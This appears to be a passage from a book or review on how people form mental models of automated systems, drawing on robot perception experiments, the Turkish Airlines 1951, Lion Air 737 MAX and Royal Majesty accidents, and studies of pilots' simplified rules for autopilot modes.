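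Over five trials, the share of correct predictions went from 26% to 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%. The first figure is well below chance because Pepper was scripted to have unusual eyesight, so the only correct predictions came from the two people who had expected it to see through the opaque curtain and the four who had expected the transparent one to block its view. Most of the improvement came after a single demonstration. In the fifth trial, about three in ten predictions were still wrong, even though participants had already watched four demonstrations.

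Thellman and Ziemke describe this as "tuning in" to the robot's senses. However, the experimenter alternated the ball's direction between trials, so Pepper also alternated the arm it pointed with. A participant could have predicted every answer by noticing this pattern, without forming any belief about what Pepper saw. Finding out whether people had learned about the robot's vision or only about its pointing would require a less regular sequence or a new task that depended on the same ability.

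The fourth experiment tested whether describing the robot's abilities improves people's predictions. One group of 32 people read a message about these abilities before each of three trials, and another group of 33 did not. The first message stated that the robot could see through structures opaque to humans. The second stated that it could not see through structures transparent to humans, and the third that it could neither locate objects by sound nor see through opaque structures. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched these abilities.

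The group that had read the messages got 24 of 38 predictions right (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). Of the three trials, only the opaque one showed a significant difference, with the group that had read the messages doing better by 42 percentage points (p = 0.020).

Thellman and Ziemke suggest that verbal information may be of limited value before a first encounter, perhaps because people's assumptions are too strong for it to change. But their data are also consistent with a substantial benefit, because with so few predictions the true overall difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 40 points in favour of the messages. The opaque result also needs caution, because it is one of three separate tests and would narrowly miss a significance threshold adjusted for that.

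The messages themselves may have confused participants. In the first trial, participants read that the robot could see through opaque structures, and in the third they read that a robot of the same model could not. Anyone who believed the first message had reason to distrust the third. An operator who receives a single consistent description of one machine might find it more useful.

### A cup the robot could not pass

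In the third curtain experiment, Pepper always gave an answer that revealed what it had registered. A robot that simply fails gives the observer much less information. In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Yanco and Phillips showed people a video of someone asking a robot for a cup just out of its reach. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed the written answers from the same online experiment, for which they counted 372 participants.

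The robot, a two-armed Baxter, did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. Each reaction came with or without a shake of the head, making six versions. The researchers did not tell participants that the cup was slightly out of reach.

The gestures did not get this across. Participants thought the robot should explain itself, whichever version they had seen. They took the headshake for disobedience and found the purpose of the arm movement unclear. When Han and Yanco asked why they wanted an explanation, 98 people (26%) wrote that the failure had not matched their expectations. Another 82 wanted to confirm that the robot could do the task, would do it, or would do it correctly. Forty-three wanted to fix the problem or get help with it, and 21 wanted to correct their own actions. Someone who knew that the cup was just out of reach could have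 solved the problem by pushing it closer.

Wang and colleagues, including Han, later described the cup as out of view as well as out of reach. In their account, the robot was tidying the middle of a table and had not scanned the end where the cup stood. They conclude that participants expected the robot to pass the cup because they assumed it had a human's field of view. This would make the study direct evidence that people assume by default that a robot perceives as a human does.

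The earlier descriptions don't fit that interpretation well. Han and Yanco mention only the cup's distance as the cause of the failure, and the robot looked at the cup in four of the six versions. The experiment is better evidence that people misjudge how far a robot can reach, and that they may mistake a physical limit for unwillingness. An observer who sees only the failure cannot tell whether the robot failed to detect the cup or could not reach it.

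### Five weeks on a rehabilitation ward

People who work with a robot every day have far more opportunity to learn about it than people who watch a few videos. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled the rehabilitation unit where they worked. The robot sent an alert to their phones when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. It entered rooms 7,656 times during the study.

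The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot and rated how sure they were of each answer. Gebellí and colleagues call the accuracy of the answers objective understanding and the self-ratings subjective understanding. Some questions covered things staff could learn from the introductory tutorial or daily work, such as what to do when something blocked the robot's way. Two others were about how the robot detected a standing person and how it detected a closed door. The system disclosed this information only if staff pressed a button marked "explain me more" during a relevant alert.

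People's confidence began to exceed their knowledge during the tutorial. Among the 19 people who answered both before and after it, the average self-rating for topics it did not cover rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of correct answers on those topics did not change significantly, going from 24% to 30%. Each question had five options, so guessing alone would give 20%.

Gebellí and colleagues compared the answers with the hours each person had been logged in to the robot's app. On the sensing questions, among people who had not requested the relevant explanation, those with more hours tended to rate themselves higher (r = 0.30) but answer less accurately (r = −0.40). The researchers had predicted that accuracy would not rise with use, but they had not expected it to fall. They attribute the fall to robot behaviour that differed from what staff intuitively expected,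 combined with a lack of feedback that could have corrected them.

Time on the ward showed a similar pattern, but too weakly to be statistically significant. People who had worked alongside the robot for at least a month rated themselves higher on the sensing questions than those who had worked with it for up to a week (an average of 0.45 versus 0.27), but their accuracy was slightly lower (17% versus 20%). The study also had only about 15 respondents per round because of shifts and holidays, and logged-in hours are a rough measure of use, so the correlations do not prove that using the robot made anyone's understanding worse. The evidence that confidence can grow without knowledge is stronger, since this also happened when the same people answered before and after the tutorial.

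Daily contact taught the staff little about the robot's sensing because a mistaken belief about it would rarely lead to a wrong prediction. The robot treated a door as closed when it could find no path into the room. A nurse who thought it looked for the door handle would still correctly expect an alert at a closed door. The nurse would be wrong only in unusual cases, such as when a large cart stood in an open doorway, where the robot could report a closed door. A nurse who never sees such a case, or who dismisses the alert as a glitch, has no reason to change their mind, and a confident nurse is less likely to check. In the curtain experiment, by contrast, every trial showed participants whether their prediction was right.

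*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* describes first impressions of robots as dominated by appearance and by novelty effects that fade over weeks. On the ward, at least, staff did not go on to form accurate beliefs about the sensors. As the weeks passed, staff who were moderately or very sure of an answer increasingly gave "using the robot" as how they knew it. Many of those who were moderately sure also admitted guessing.

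## When operators do not know which sensor controls which function

The hospital staff who misunderstood how their robot detected a closed door risked little more than a confusing alert. A mistake about which sensor supplies which computer can be fatal in an airliner, where several sensors may measure the same quantity and several computers share control of the aircraft. Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed while approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The pilots knew that one of their instruments was faulty but did not know that the engine controls depended on it.

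The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written at the Board's request, also examined why the pilots acted as they did. The two reports agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis.

### A height of minus eight feet

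A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. The 737-800 has two. The left one supplies the captain's display, the left autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets the engines' thrust. The right one supplies the first officer's display and the right autopilot. Dekker writes that the autothrottle always uses the left altimeter, but the Dutch Safety Board writes that it switches to the right one if the left signals a fault. On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch. Investigators never found out why the reading was wrong.

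The first officer, who was new to the 737, was flying with the right autopilot on. The captain was instructing, and a third pilot observed as safety pilot. Air traffic control kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet until it lined up with the runway, 5.5 nautical miles out. By then it was about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping line aircraft follow to the runway. To reach the glide path from above, the crew selected a mode that makes the aircraft descend at a chosen rate.

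That selection met the last condition for "retard flare", a mode in which the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle just before touchdown. The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, an active speed mode, and an aircraft that is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false reading had already met the height condition. The thrust levers began moving to idle about a second after the crew selected the descent.

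The right autopilot received the correct height and kept the aircraft on the glide path. As the speed fell, it could do this only by raising the nose. It did not correct the speed, because the autothrottle controlled that. At 750 feet the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots. At 460 feet, with the speed down to 107 knots, the control columns began to vibrate, warning that the wings were about to lose lift.

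One of the pilots pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled, and it hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway.

### Why the fault could seem isolated

The false height had already set off the landing gear warning horn several times during the descent, first at about 8,000 feet, and the captain remarked "radio altimeter". Dekker maintains that the manual did not connect the horn with the altimeter. However, the passage quoted in the study sets one of the horn's thresholds at 800 feet of radio altitude, and the captain evidently suspected a link. But the crew had no reason to connect the altimeter with the autothrottle.

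The pilots' training material was misleading. The manual stated that two independent radio altimeters each supplied data to their own flight control computer. A computer-based course added that the autothrottle took its commands from "the FCC" (flight control computer). The course's example showed the left computer in charge and connected to the autothrottle, but there was no matching example for the right. On flight 1951, the right computer was in charge. From this, a pilot could reasonably conclude that the autothrottle was using the right altimeter and that the fault on the left did not matter.

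Dekker calls this a buggy mental model, meaning incomplete or inaccurate knowledge of how something works. In the notation used earlier, the pilot's h′ for the autothrottle has the right-hand reading where the real h has the left-hand one. The left altimeter is therefore a hidden input, even though the captain's display shows its reading.

Dekker also examined another approved training organisation's course. One exam question was about what happens when the first officer's (right) radio altimeter is inoperative. The correct answer was that pilots should not use the right autopilot for the approach. One wrong answer was that the autothrottle would no longer reduce thrust automatically on landing. A very alert student might have worked out from this that the autothrottle did not depend on the right altimeter, but the course did not explain what a false reading from the left one would do.

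It is less certain that the flight 1951 crew reasoned this way. Turkish Airlines pilots normally used the right autopilot whenever the first officer was flying, so this choice does not show that they were guarding against the left altimeter. They also tried to engage the left autopilot about a minute before the final descent, in line with the airline's practice of using both. Engaging it would have brought the left altimeter back into use. Lacagnina (2010) reports in *Automation at Odds* that the left autopilot would not engage because it was receiving the false height.

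During the final descent the safety pilot announced a radio altimeter failure. The captain acknowledged it, and nobody discussed it further. The crew may have believed the fault was isolated, or they may not have thought about its effects at all. The evidence is much stronger for Dekker's narrower claim that the crew's manuals and training gave them no way of knowing that the left altimeter controlled the autothrottle. The Dutch Safety Board likewise concludes that they could not have known.

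Boeing knew more than the pilots did. In 2004 it added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, telling crews not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing if a radio altimeter was inoperative. That year Boeing also reviewed two incidents in which retard flare had activated at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided the activations were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene.

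Boeing told the Board that an in-flight checklist has to start from a fault that pilots can readily identify, and this fault produced no alert. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information, but held that Boeing should have told airlines and pilots another way, such as in a bulletin.

The design also varied from one 737 to another. From 2006, new aircraft with a different make of autothrottle had software that compared the two altimeters and was meant to block retard flare if they differed by more than 20 feet. Twelve of the 52 Boeing 737-800s delivered to Turkish Airlines came with this software, but the crashed aircraft could not use it. Tests after the accident showed that the software did not always prevent retard flare from coming on. Boeing then told airlines that the autothrottle on "some 737s" used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. Dekker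 points out that pilots could not tell whether they were flying one of these aircraft.

### One word for two modes

When the thrust levers moved to idle, the word RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays. The 737 uses this word for two autothrottle modes.

| | Retard descent | Retard flare |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Descending with idle thrust | Just before touchdown |
| Protection against low speed | Yes, once the next mode (ARM) begins | No |
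| If a pilot pushes the thrust levers forward | They stay there, once in ARM | The autothrottle pulls them back |
| Word on the display | RETARD | RETARD |

The crew could not tell from the word alone which mode they were in, but the context offered a clue. In the descent mode they had chosen, the autothrottle should have shown MCP SPD, meaning it was holding the selected speed. Dekker doubts that a first officer on only his 17th flight in a 737 would have remembered this, but that argument does not apply to the captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours on the type. The manual also stated that the speed mode engages when the aircraft reaches the glide path. A pilot who knew this rule and read the display could have noticed that something was wrong, but could not have told why.

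However, the Boeing research mentioned earlier showed that pilots often miss changes on this display. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to call out every change, but according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, the cockpit recording contains no evidence that this crew did so. Some of the airline's other 737 pilots told investigators that they checked the changes without calling them out.

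At first, the aircraft's behaviour gave no sign of trouble. It had to lose height and speed at the same time, which is difficult in a 737-800, so the crew expected idle thrust. When the aircraft reached the glide path at 1,300 feet, its speed was 169 knots, still above the target of 160. The crew then extended the flaps fully and lowered the target to 144. For about 70 seconds, a working autothrottle would have kept the thrust levers in the same position.

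Thrust should then have increased to hold 144 knots, but it stayed at idle. Dekker calls this a non-event and cites research showing that people are poor at noticing when an expected change doesn't happen. By the Dutch Safety Board's timings, 24 seconds passed between the speed dropping below its target and the stall warning. The crew spent most of that time on the landing checklist, which directed their eyes to the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes.

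During those seconds, however, the nose was rising, and at 126 knots the frame around the airspeed figure changed colour and began to flash. The crew missed these signs, which they could have understood without knowing anything about the altimeter. Dekker's explanation is therefore very convincing for the first 70 seconds but less complete for the rest.

### The missed go-around

The Board gives more weight to procedure. When visibility was poor, Turkish Airlines required crews to finish preparing for landing by 1,000 feet or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The flight 1951 crew had not finished the landing checklist at 1,000 feet or at 500, but the captain called out both heights and continued. The captain was teaching as well as supervising the flight, and just before the stall warning the safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down.

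The Board also criticised air traffic control. Under their own rules, the controllers should have offered the crew the short approach and told them to descend below 2,000 feet to meet the glide path from below. More than half of the approaches to that runway were short ones. On flight 1951, the short approach added to the crew's work and made idle thrust look normal. The Board also found stall training weak, because the rules did not require pilots to practise responding to a stall warning again after qualifying on an aircraft type. As a result, the captain had not practised this for many years.

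Dekker does not dispute that the rules called for a go-around, but asks why so many crews continue the approach anyway. NASA researchers describe a pattern called plan continuation, in which strong early signs that an approach is going well outweigh weaker, later signs that it is not. On flight 1951, the aircraft had reached the glide path and was slowing as intended, and the crew had permission to land. Dekker argues that reminding crews of the rule does little good because they can already recite it.

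This explains the decision, but the rule is still useful. The crew could have gone around at 1,000 feet without knowing anything about the altimeter. They would have needed thrust, so they would have discovered the problem with more height to deal with it.

Earlier flights also suggest that the knowledge gap alone was not enough to cause a crash. The same aircraft had entered retard flare too early on the two preceding days, and both crews switched off the autothrottle and autopilot and continued safely. Dekker found no evidence that those crews had understood the fault either. On flight 1951, the descent to the glideslope from above hid the fault for over a minute, and the crew were then occupied with the checklist.

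However, the procedural findings do not remove the hazard that Dekker identified. Even if pilots watch their speed more closely, as Boeing told them to after the accident, a single faulty altimeter can still cut the thrust.

Most readers of the official report did not see Dekker's full argument. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) reports that, according to the New York Times, the Board largely left out Dekker's study after comments from American parties, including Boeing. The NZ Herald reported the response of a US official who had worked on the investigation, who said that changes after such comments were not unusual. The Board published the study in January 2020, a day after the New York Times investigation appeared. The 2010 report had already stated the central fact about the altimeter but gave less prominence to its implications.

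### A function the pilots had not heard of

The New York Times returned to the Amsterdam crash because of two more recent ones. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people, according to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. The accidents involved different inputs and phases of flight from Amsterdam, as Boeing said when it objected to the comparison, but in the Lion Air crash, too, an automated function acted on a false reading from one side of the aircraft.

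The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing designed to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of 737s. MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On the Lion Air flight, it relied on the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. That sensor was giving false values. Drawing on the official investigations, Barshi, Degani and colleagues note in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS.

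The crew therefore could not know what switched MCAS on. It operates only when the flaps are up, so the crew unknowingly armed it when they raised the flaps after takeoff, a routine step. When the nose began to drop, the captain had the flaps partly extended again, which stopped MCAS. The flaps later came up again, with no discussion in the published transcript, and MCAS resumed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down.

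MCAS also changed what the control column did. If an autopilot fault drives the stabilizer nose-down, a pilot can stop the motor by pulling back on the column, which triggers a switch under the cockpit floor. MCAS has to work while a pilot is pulling back, so the designers disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back could therefore stop a nose-down movement caused by an autopilot fault but not one caused by MCAS. Pilots who did not know which function was moving the stabilizer could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

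The Lion Air captain counteracted 21 successive MCAS activations with the thumb switches on the control column. The first officer then took over and did not use the switches enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had found an effective response without knowing the cause, but apparently never told the first officer about it. A pilot who understood MCAS would have had specific information to pass on.

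Besides MCAS, the crew faced a stall warning that had been shaking the captain's control column since takeoff, and other alerts showing that the left and right instruments disagreed. Barshi and colleagues think stress was already impairing the first officer's performance before MCAS acted. They also note that the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and the procedure for disabling it. Knowing that a function exists is evidently not always enough to recognise it and respond in time.

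### A change of source that nobody noticed

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with an autopilot that steered by GPS. The next evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), found that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

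About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had come apart. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading, but does not account for sideways drift. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark, as the NTSB (1997) explained in a letter on the accident. The autopilot continued to follow the estimated position while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. The 17-mile error built up over more than 30 hours, averaging roughly half a mile an hour.

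As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres, according to an earlier letter from the NTSB (1995). The alarm would work well if the GPS receiver suddenly reported a position miles away. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two estimates that both ignored the drift, so they could agree closely while the ship moved steadily off course.

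The officers also missed evidence from outside the autopilot. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged the report but took no action. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which the crew used to confirm their real position after the grounding. The NTSB (1997) listed among the contributing factors inadequate international standards for designing and testing integrated bridge systems and for training officers to use them.

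### What a second sensor could have told each crew

In the Amsterdam and Royal Majesty cases, equipment on board had the correct figure. The same was probably true on the Lion Air flight, where only the captain's stall warning activated. Comparing readings would have been most useful on the Royal Majesty, whose officers could have recognised a 17-mile disagreement between GPS and Loran-C as dangerous without understanding the autopilot's software. They may have understood how the autopilot was designed to work, but they did not know that its data source had changed. A better manual would have helped with that only if it had led them to check.

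The Turkish Airlines crew had already recognised the false reading. Comparing the altimeters would have confirmed that the left one was wrong, but it would not have shown them that the autothrottle depended on it. One sentence in the manual could have told them, although someone would still have had to remember it during a busy approach. The Lion Air crew needed to know more than this. They needed to know that MCAS existed, which sensor it used, that retracting the flaps armed it and how to stop it. Nobody had told them about MCAS, and comparing their instruments could have shown them only which side was faulty.

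## Why training and routine leave inputs out of the mental model

The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 could not have learned from their manuals which altimeter controlled the autothrottle. Better manuals would close only some of these gaps, because pilots also forget the conditions that affect the automation, or never learn them, and can then fly for years without noticing. Much of the evidence concerns the Boeing 737-300. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a survey of its pilots, observations of training sessions and a simulator experiment.

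### What 737 pilots could not predict

Pilots of the 737-300 can program a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, into the flight management computer, or set a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, on a control panel. A survey asked 887 pilots at one airline how well they understood this system, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. The more experienced pilots were more confident. Among those with at least 1,200 hours of airline service on the aircraft, 67% disagreed with the statement, compared with 28% of the rest.

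The pilots also described specific surprises, and 28 reports concerned indirect or uncommanded mode transitions, which are mode changes that nobody commanded. The autothrottle on flight 1951 made one when it entered retard flare. The most common example in the survey began with a pilot selecting a rate of climb or descent. If holding that rate takes the airspeed too far from its target, the automation switches to a mode that prioritizes airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent may change dramatically. The pilot can see the airspeed but may not know that it can trigger a mode change.

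Other surprises occurred because the pilot had not met a required condition. For example, a programmed descent starts on time only if the pilot has also selected a lower altitude on the control panel. Otherwise the aircraft stays at cruising altitude and slows down.

For the simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits for an average of 1,011 hours, and six were about to finish their training on the 737-300. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded the pilot's actions and introduced failures. The researchers asked most of their questions during quiet parts of the flight, so that pilots had to use their knowledge in context.

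Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about less familiar situations.

| Question or task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 included disconnecting the autothrottle, 16 did not |
| Predict the two main autothrottle messages during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
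| State when go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the height |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the automation controls speed on a programmed descent path | 9 knew |

In the takeoff question, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards takeoff thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so if the pilot pulls them back and lets go before then, they move forward again. Above that speed, they stay where the pilot puts them. When the researchers asked the 16 pilots directly about the autothrottle, three realised what they had left out. One of the four who had disconnected it thought this was standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

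Two pilots later argued that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt that someone who does not expect the levers to move would be ready to do so. The experiment cannot settle this, because the pilots only described the procedure.

A few pilots knew how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but failed to apply this to the aborted takeoff, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Sarter and Woods had seen the same problem while observing ten crews in training courses that taught "recipes" for specific tasks. Other pilots had evidently never considered how the autothrottle would behave. One participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

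### Forty-four rules for four modes

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to work out why pilots miss some conditions and remember others. Javaux first wrote down exactly when the 737's autopilot changes mode. This took 44 rules for four vertical modes: altitude hold, altitude acquire (which levels the aircraft off at a selected altitude), level change and vertical speed.

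The operations manual was not enough to reconstruct the rules. Information about a single mode was scattered across several sections, and Javaux found it sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong. Completing the rules took a maintenance training manual, simulator sessions, and interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer. Some behaviour that the instructors knew about did not appear in the operations manual, so a pilot who had memorised it would still have had an incomplete model.

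Each rule is a logical condition. For example, the autopilot enters vertical speed mode if

(altitude acquire is active) AND (the pilot changes the selected altitude) AND (the change exceeds 100 feet)

Javaux first tried to measure how demanding each rule was by counting the checks a person would need to make. If each of the three conditions is equally likely to be true or false, half the time the first check settles the matter. A quarter of the time it takes two checks, and a quarter of the time it takes three. The average is

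(½ × 1) + (¼ × 2) + (¼ × 3) = 1.75 checks

This measure gave high scores to the rules for engaging altitude hold, level change and vertical speed, which are complicated when the aircraft is on approach. However, it could not predict which mistakes pilots would make, so Javaux looked at how often pilots encounter each rule and each condition within it.

### Conditions that are almost always true

The first mechanism is frequential simplification. Pilots remember a rule only weakly if they rarely encounter it. Even when they use a rule often and remember it well, they may forget any condition that is nearly always true, because that condition almost never affects the outcome.

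Altitude hold is the clearest case. A pilot who wants to level off at the current altitude presses a switch. The full rule is

altitude hold engages = (switch pressed) AND NOT (glideslope mode active)

In glideslope mode, the autopilot follows a radio beam down to the runway. Pilots use altitude hold several times on a normal flight but rarely need it during the final descent, so the second condition is almost always satisfied. The rule they remember becomes

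altitude hold engages = (switch pressed)

Suppose a pilot presses the switch 1,000 times, and glideslope mode is active for two of them. The shorter rule gives the right prediction the other 998 times, so the pilot has good reason to trust it until air traffic control asks the pilot to stop descending on final approach. According to Javaux, the pilot then presses the switch repeatedly without effect.

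A pilot can make the switch work by disconnecting the autopilot, turning off both flight directors (which display steering guidance), re-engaging the autopilot and then pressing the switch. This is a lot to work out close to the ground. Even a pilot who remembers the missing condition has to plan one mode change in order to make another, which Javaux calls rule chaining.

The earlier studies show signs of the same mistake. In the simulator, five of the 20 pilots expected to leave approach mode by selecting another vertical mode, such as altitude hold. In the survey, six pilots reported being unable to leave approach mode when they needed to. After a request to level off and turn, one crew had tried altitude hold and a heading mode, and eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

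The pilot in this example probably knows that glideslope mode is active, since the crew selected the approach and the display shows the mode. But the pilot does not know that the mode changes what the switch does. The mode is a hidden input even though it is displayed, like the left altimeter on flight 1951.

Training can have the same effect as routine. Javaux notes that pilots usually practise abandoning a takeoff at high speed, close to the point where they would have to continue, because that is the most dangerous case. At those speeds the autothrottle no longer moves the levers. Pilots can therefore practise the procedure many times without needing to disconnect the autothrottle first, which would explain why 16 of the 20 pilots left that step out.

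### Exceptions that disappear into a general rule

The second mechanism, inferential simplification, comes from people's tendency to look for patterns. Under four of Javaux's rules, a pilot who pushes or pulls the control column hard enough overrides whichever of the four vertical modes is active. The pilot can replace these four rules with one general rule without losing any information.

Relying on a pattern becomes a problem when the pattern has an exception. In level change, vertical speed and takeoff modes, the autopilot switches to altitude acquire as the aircraft nears its selected altitude. Go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb after an abandoned landing, closely resembles takeoff mode and usually, but not always, ends the same way. A pilot could naturally conclude that every climbing mode ends with this switch.

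With both autopilots on, however, go-around mode has two extra conditions. The target altitude must be more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around begins, and the horizontal stabilizer must be in a position suitable for a single autopilot. If either condition is false, the aircraft can climb through the altitude where the pilot expected it to level off. A steady red light warns about the stabilizer, but Javaux considers it too inconspicuous because it is at the edge of the pilots' vision while they concentrate on another display.

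Frequential simplification predicts the same error. Go-arounds are rare, and both extra conditions are nearly always true when one happens, so a pilot could forget the conditions even if the general rule played no part. This example therefore cannot show whether the error comes from one mechanism, the other, or both.

### How strong is Javaux's explanation?

The explanation fits many of the mistakes that earlier researchers and instructors had reported, but the evidence for it is thin. Javaux called the results preliminary. The frequencies were instructors' estimates rather than counts from real flights, and some of those instructors rarely flew scheduled services. Instructors at the same airline, Sabena, also supplied many of the examples of pilots' errors and later confirmed some errors that the theory had predicted. The estimates and the error reports are not independent, because someone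 who remembers a rule as troublesome may also judge its conditions to be rare.

Forgetting is also hard to distinguish from never having learned. Javaux gives the automatic switch from vertical speed mode to level change as an example of a rule that applies so rarely that some pilots do not know it. In the simulator experiment, none of the six pilots finishing their training could say what would happen if they selected an excessive rate of climb, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots could. This gap in knowledge already existed at the end of training, and experience seems to have narrowed it. How often a transition occurs may still matter, since pilots who never encounter it have little chance to learn it.

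The idea is most convincing for altitude hold and the aborted takeoff. In both cases, pilots know a simple action well and almost never see it fail in their normal flying or training.

### When is a simplified model good enough?

Every operator simplifies their mental model, and most of what pilots leave out does no harm. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, propose a formal way to find the omissions that matter. The analyst describes how the machine changes state, what the user believes about those changes, and what the task requires the user to predict.

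They illustrate this with a machine that can reach its goal by two routes, one of which has undesirable effects. A condition, C1, determines which route it takes. On the acceptable route, a second condition, C2, determines whether the machine passes through an extra state that doesn't affect the task. A user needs to know about C1 to operate the machine correctly, but not about C2.

More generally, a simplified model treats some of the machine's states as the same. This is safe if those states are alike in everything that matters to the task, and if any later event takes them to states that the model also treats as the same. The shortened altitude-hold rule fails this test because it ignores whether glideslope mode is on or off, but pressing the switch levels the aircraft in one case and does nothing in the other. A wrong prediction in a single reachable state is enough to fail, even if the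 rule is right 998 times out of 1,000. Everyday experience consists mostly of common situations, so it can leave a pilot satisfied with a model that fails the test.

The display needs its own test because a pilot cannot apply a correct rule without seeing the values it depends on. Degani and Heymann give an example from another autopilot, in which an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. At 7,000 feet, the autopilot enters capture mode and begins to level off gradually. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend.

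If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there, but if the pilot selects 6,000 feet, the capture ends and the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below 7,000 feet, where the capture began. This altitude varies with the aircraft's altitude, rate of climb and acceleration, and the display does not show it. To find it, the pilot would have to read the altitude at the exact moment the mode changed.

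In one in-service incident, a crew climbing to 27,000 feet was told to descend to 24,000 feet when the aircraft was at 26,500 feet and already in capture mode. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft continued to climb slowly. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet.

According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor the training covered this condition, and pilots were practically unaware of it. Teaching pilots about it would correct their mental model but would not give them the missing number, so the manufacturer would also have to change the display or the autopilot. With altitude hold, however, the display already shows that glideslope mode is active, so a pilot who learned the full rule could apply it. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and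 Degani propose a formal procedure for generating both interfaces and user manuals.

### Searching for the missing condition

Computers can run this kind of test on a design before anyone flies it. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) applied the method to the Airbus A320, whose original automatic protection against excessive speed could make a descending aircraft climb.

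The surprise begins when an A320 is above its glide path and has to descend steeply. The pilots select a vertical speed and, as Airbus recommends, set the selected altitude to the one they would need in a go-around, which here is above the aircraft. They then extend the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed below the aircraft's current speed. The protection replaces the vertical speed mode with a mode that flies towards the selected altitude, so the aircraft climbs.

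The pilots can see the flap setting, the airspeed and the selected altitude, but to anticipate the climb they would have to connect all three with a protection they might never have seen in action. The climb happened several times in airline service. Airbus then offered a different protection, which keeps the vertical speed mode and adjusts the target rate instead.

Crow and colleagues described the relevant behaviour with six variables and about ten rules, and had a program try every possible sequence of events. The program found the unwanted climb. They then added a model of a pilot who had forgotten the rare transition. As they expected, the same sequence exposed the difference between the pilot's prediction and the automation's behaviour. The search found no problem in the revised design. They already knew about the incidents, so their reconstruction doesn't show whether the method would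 have found the fault in time.

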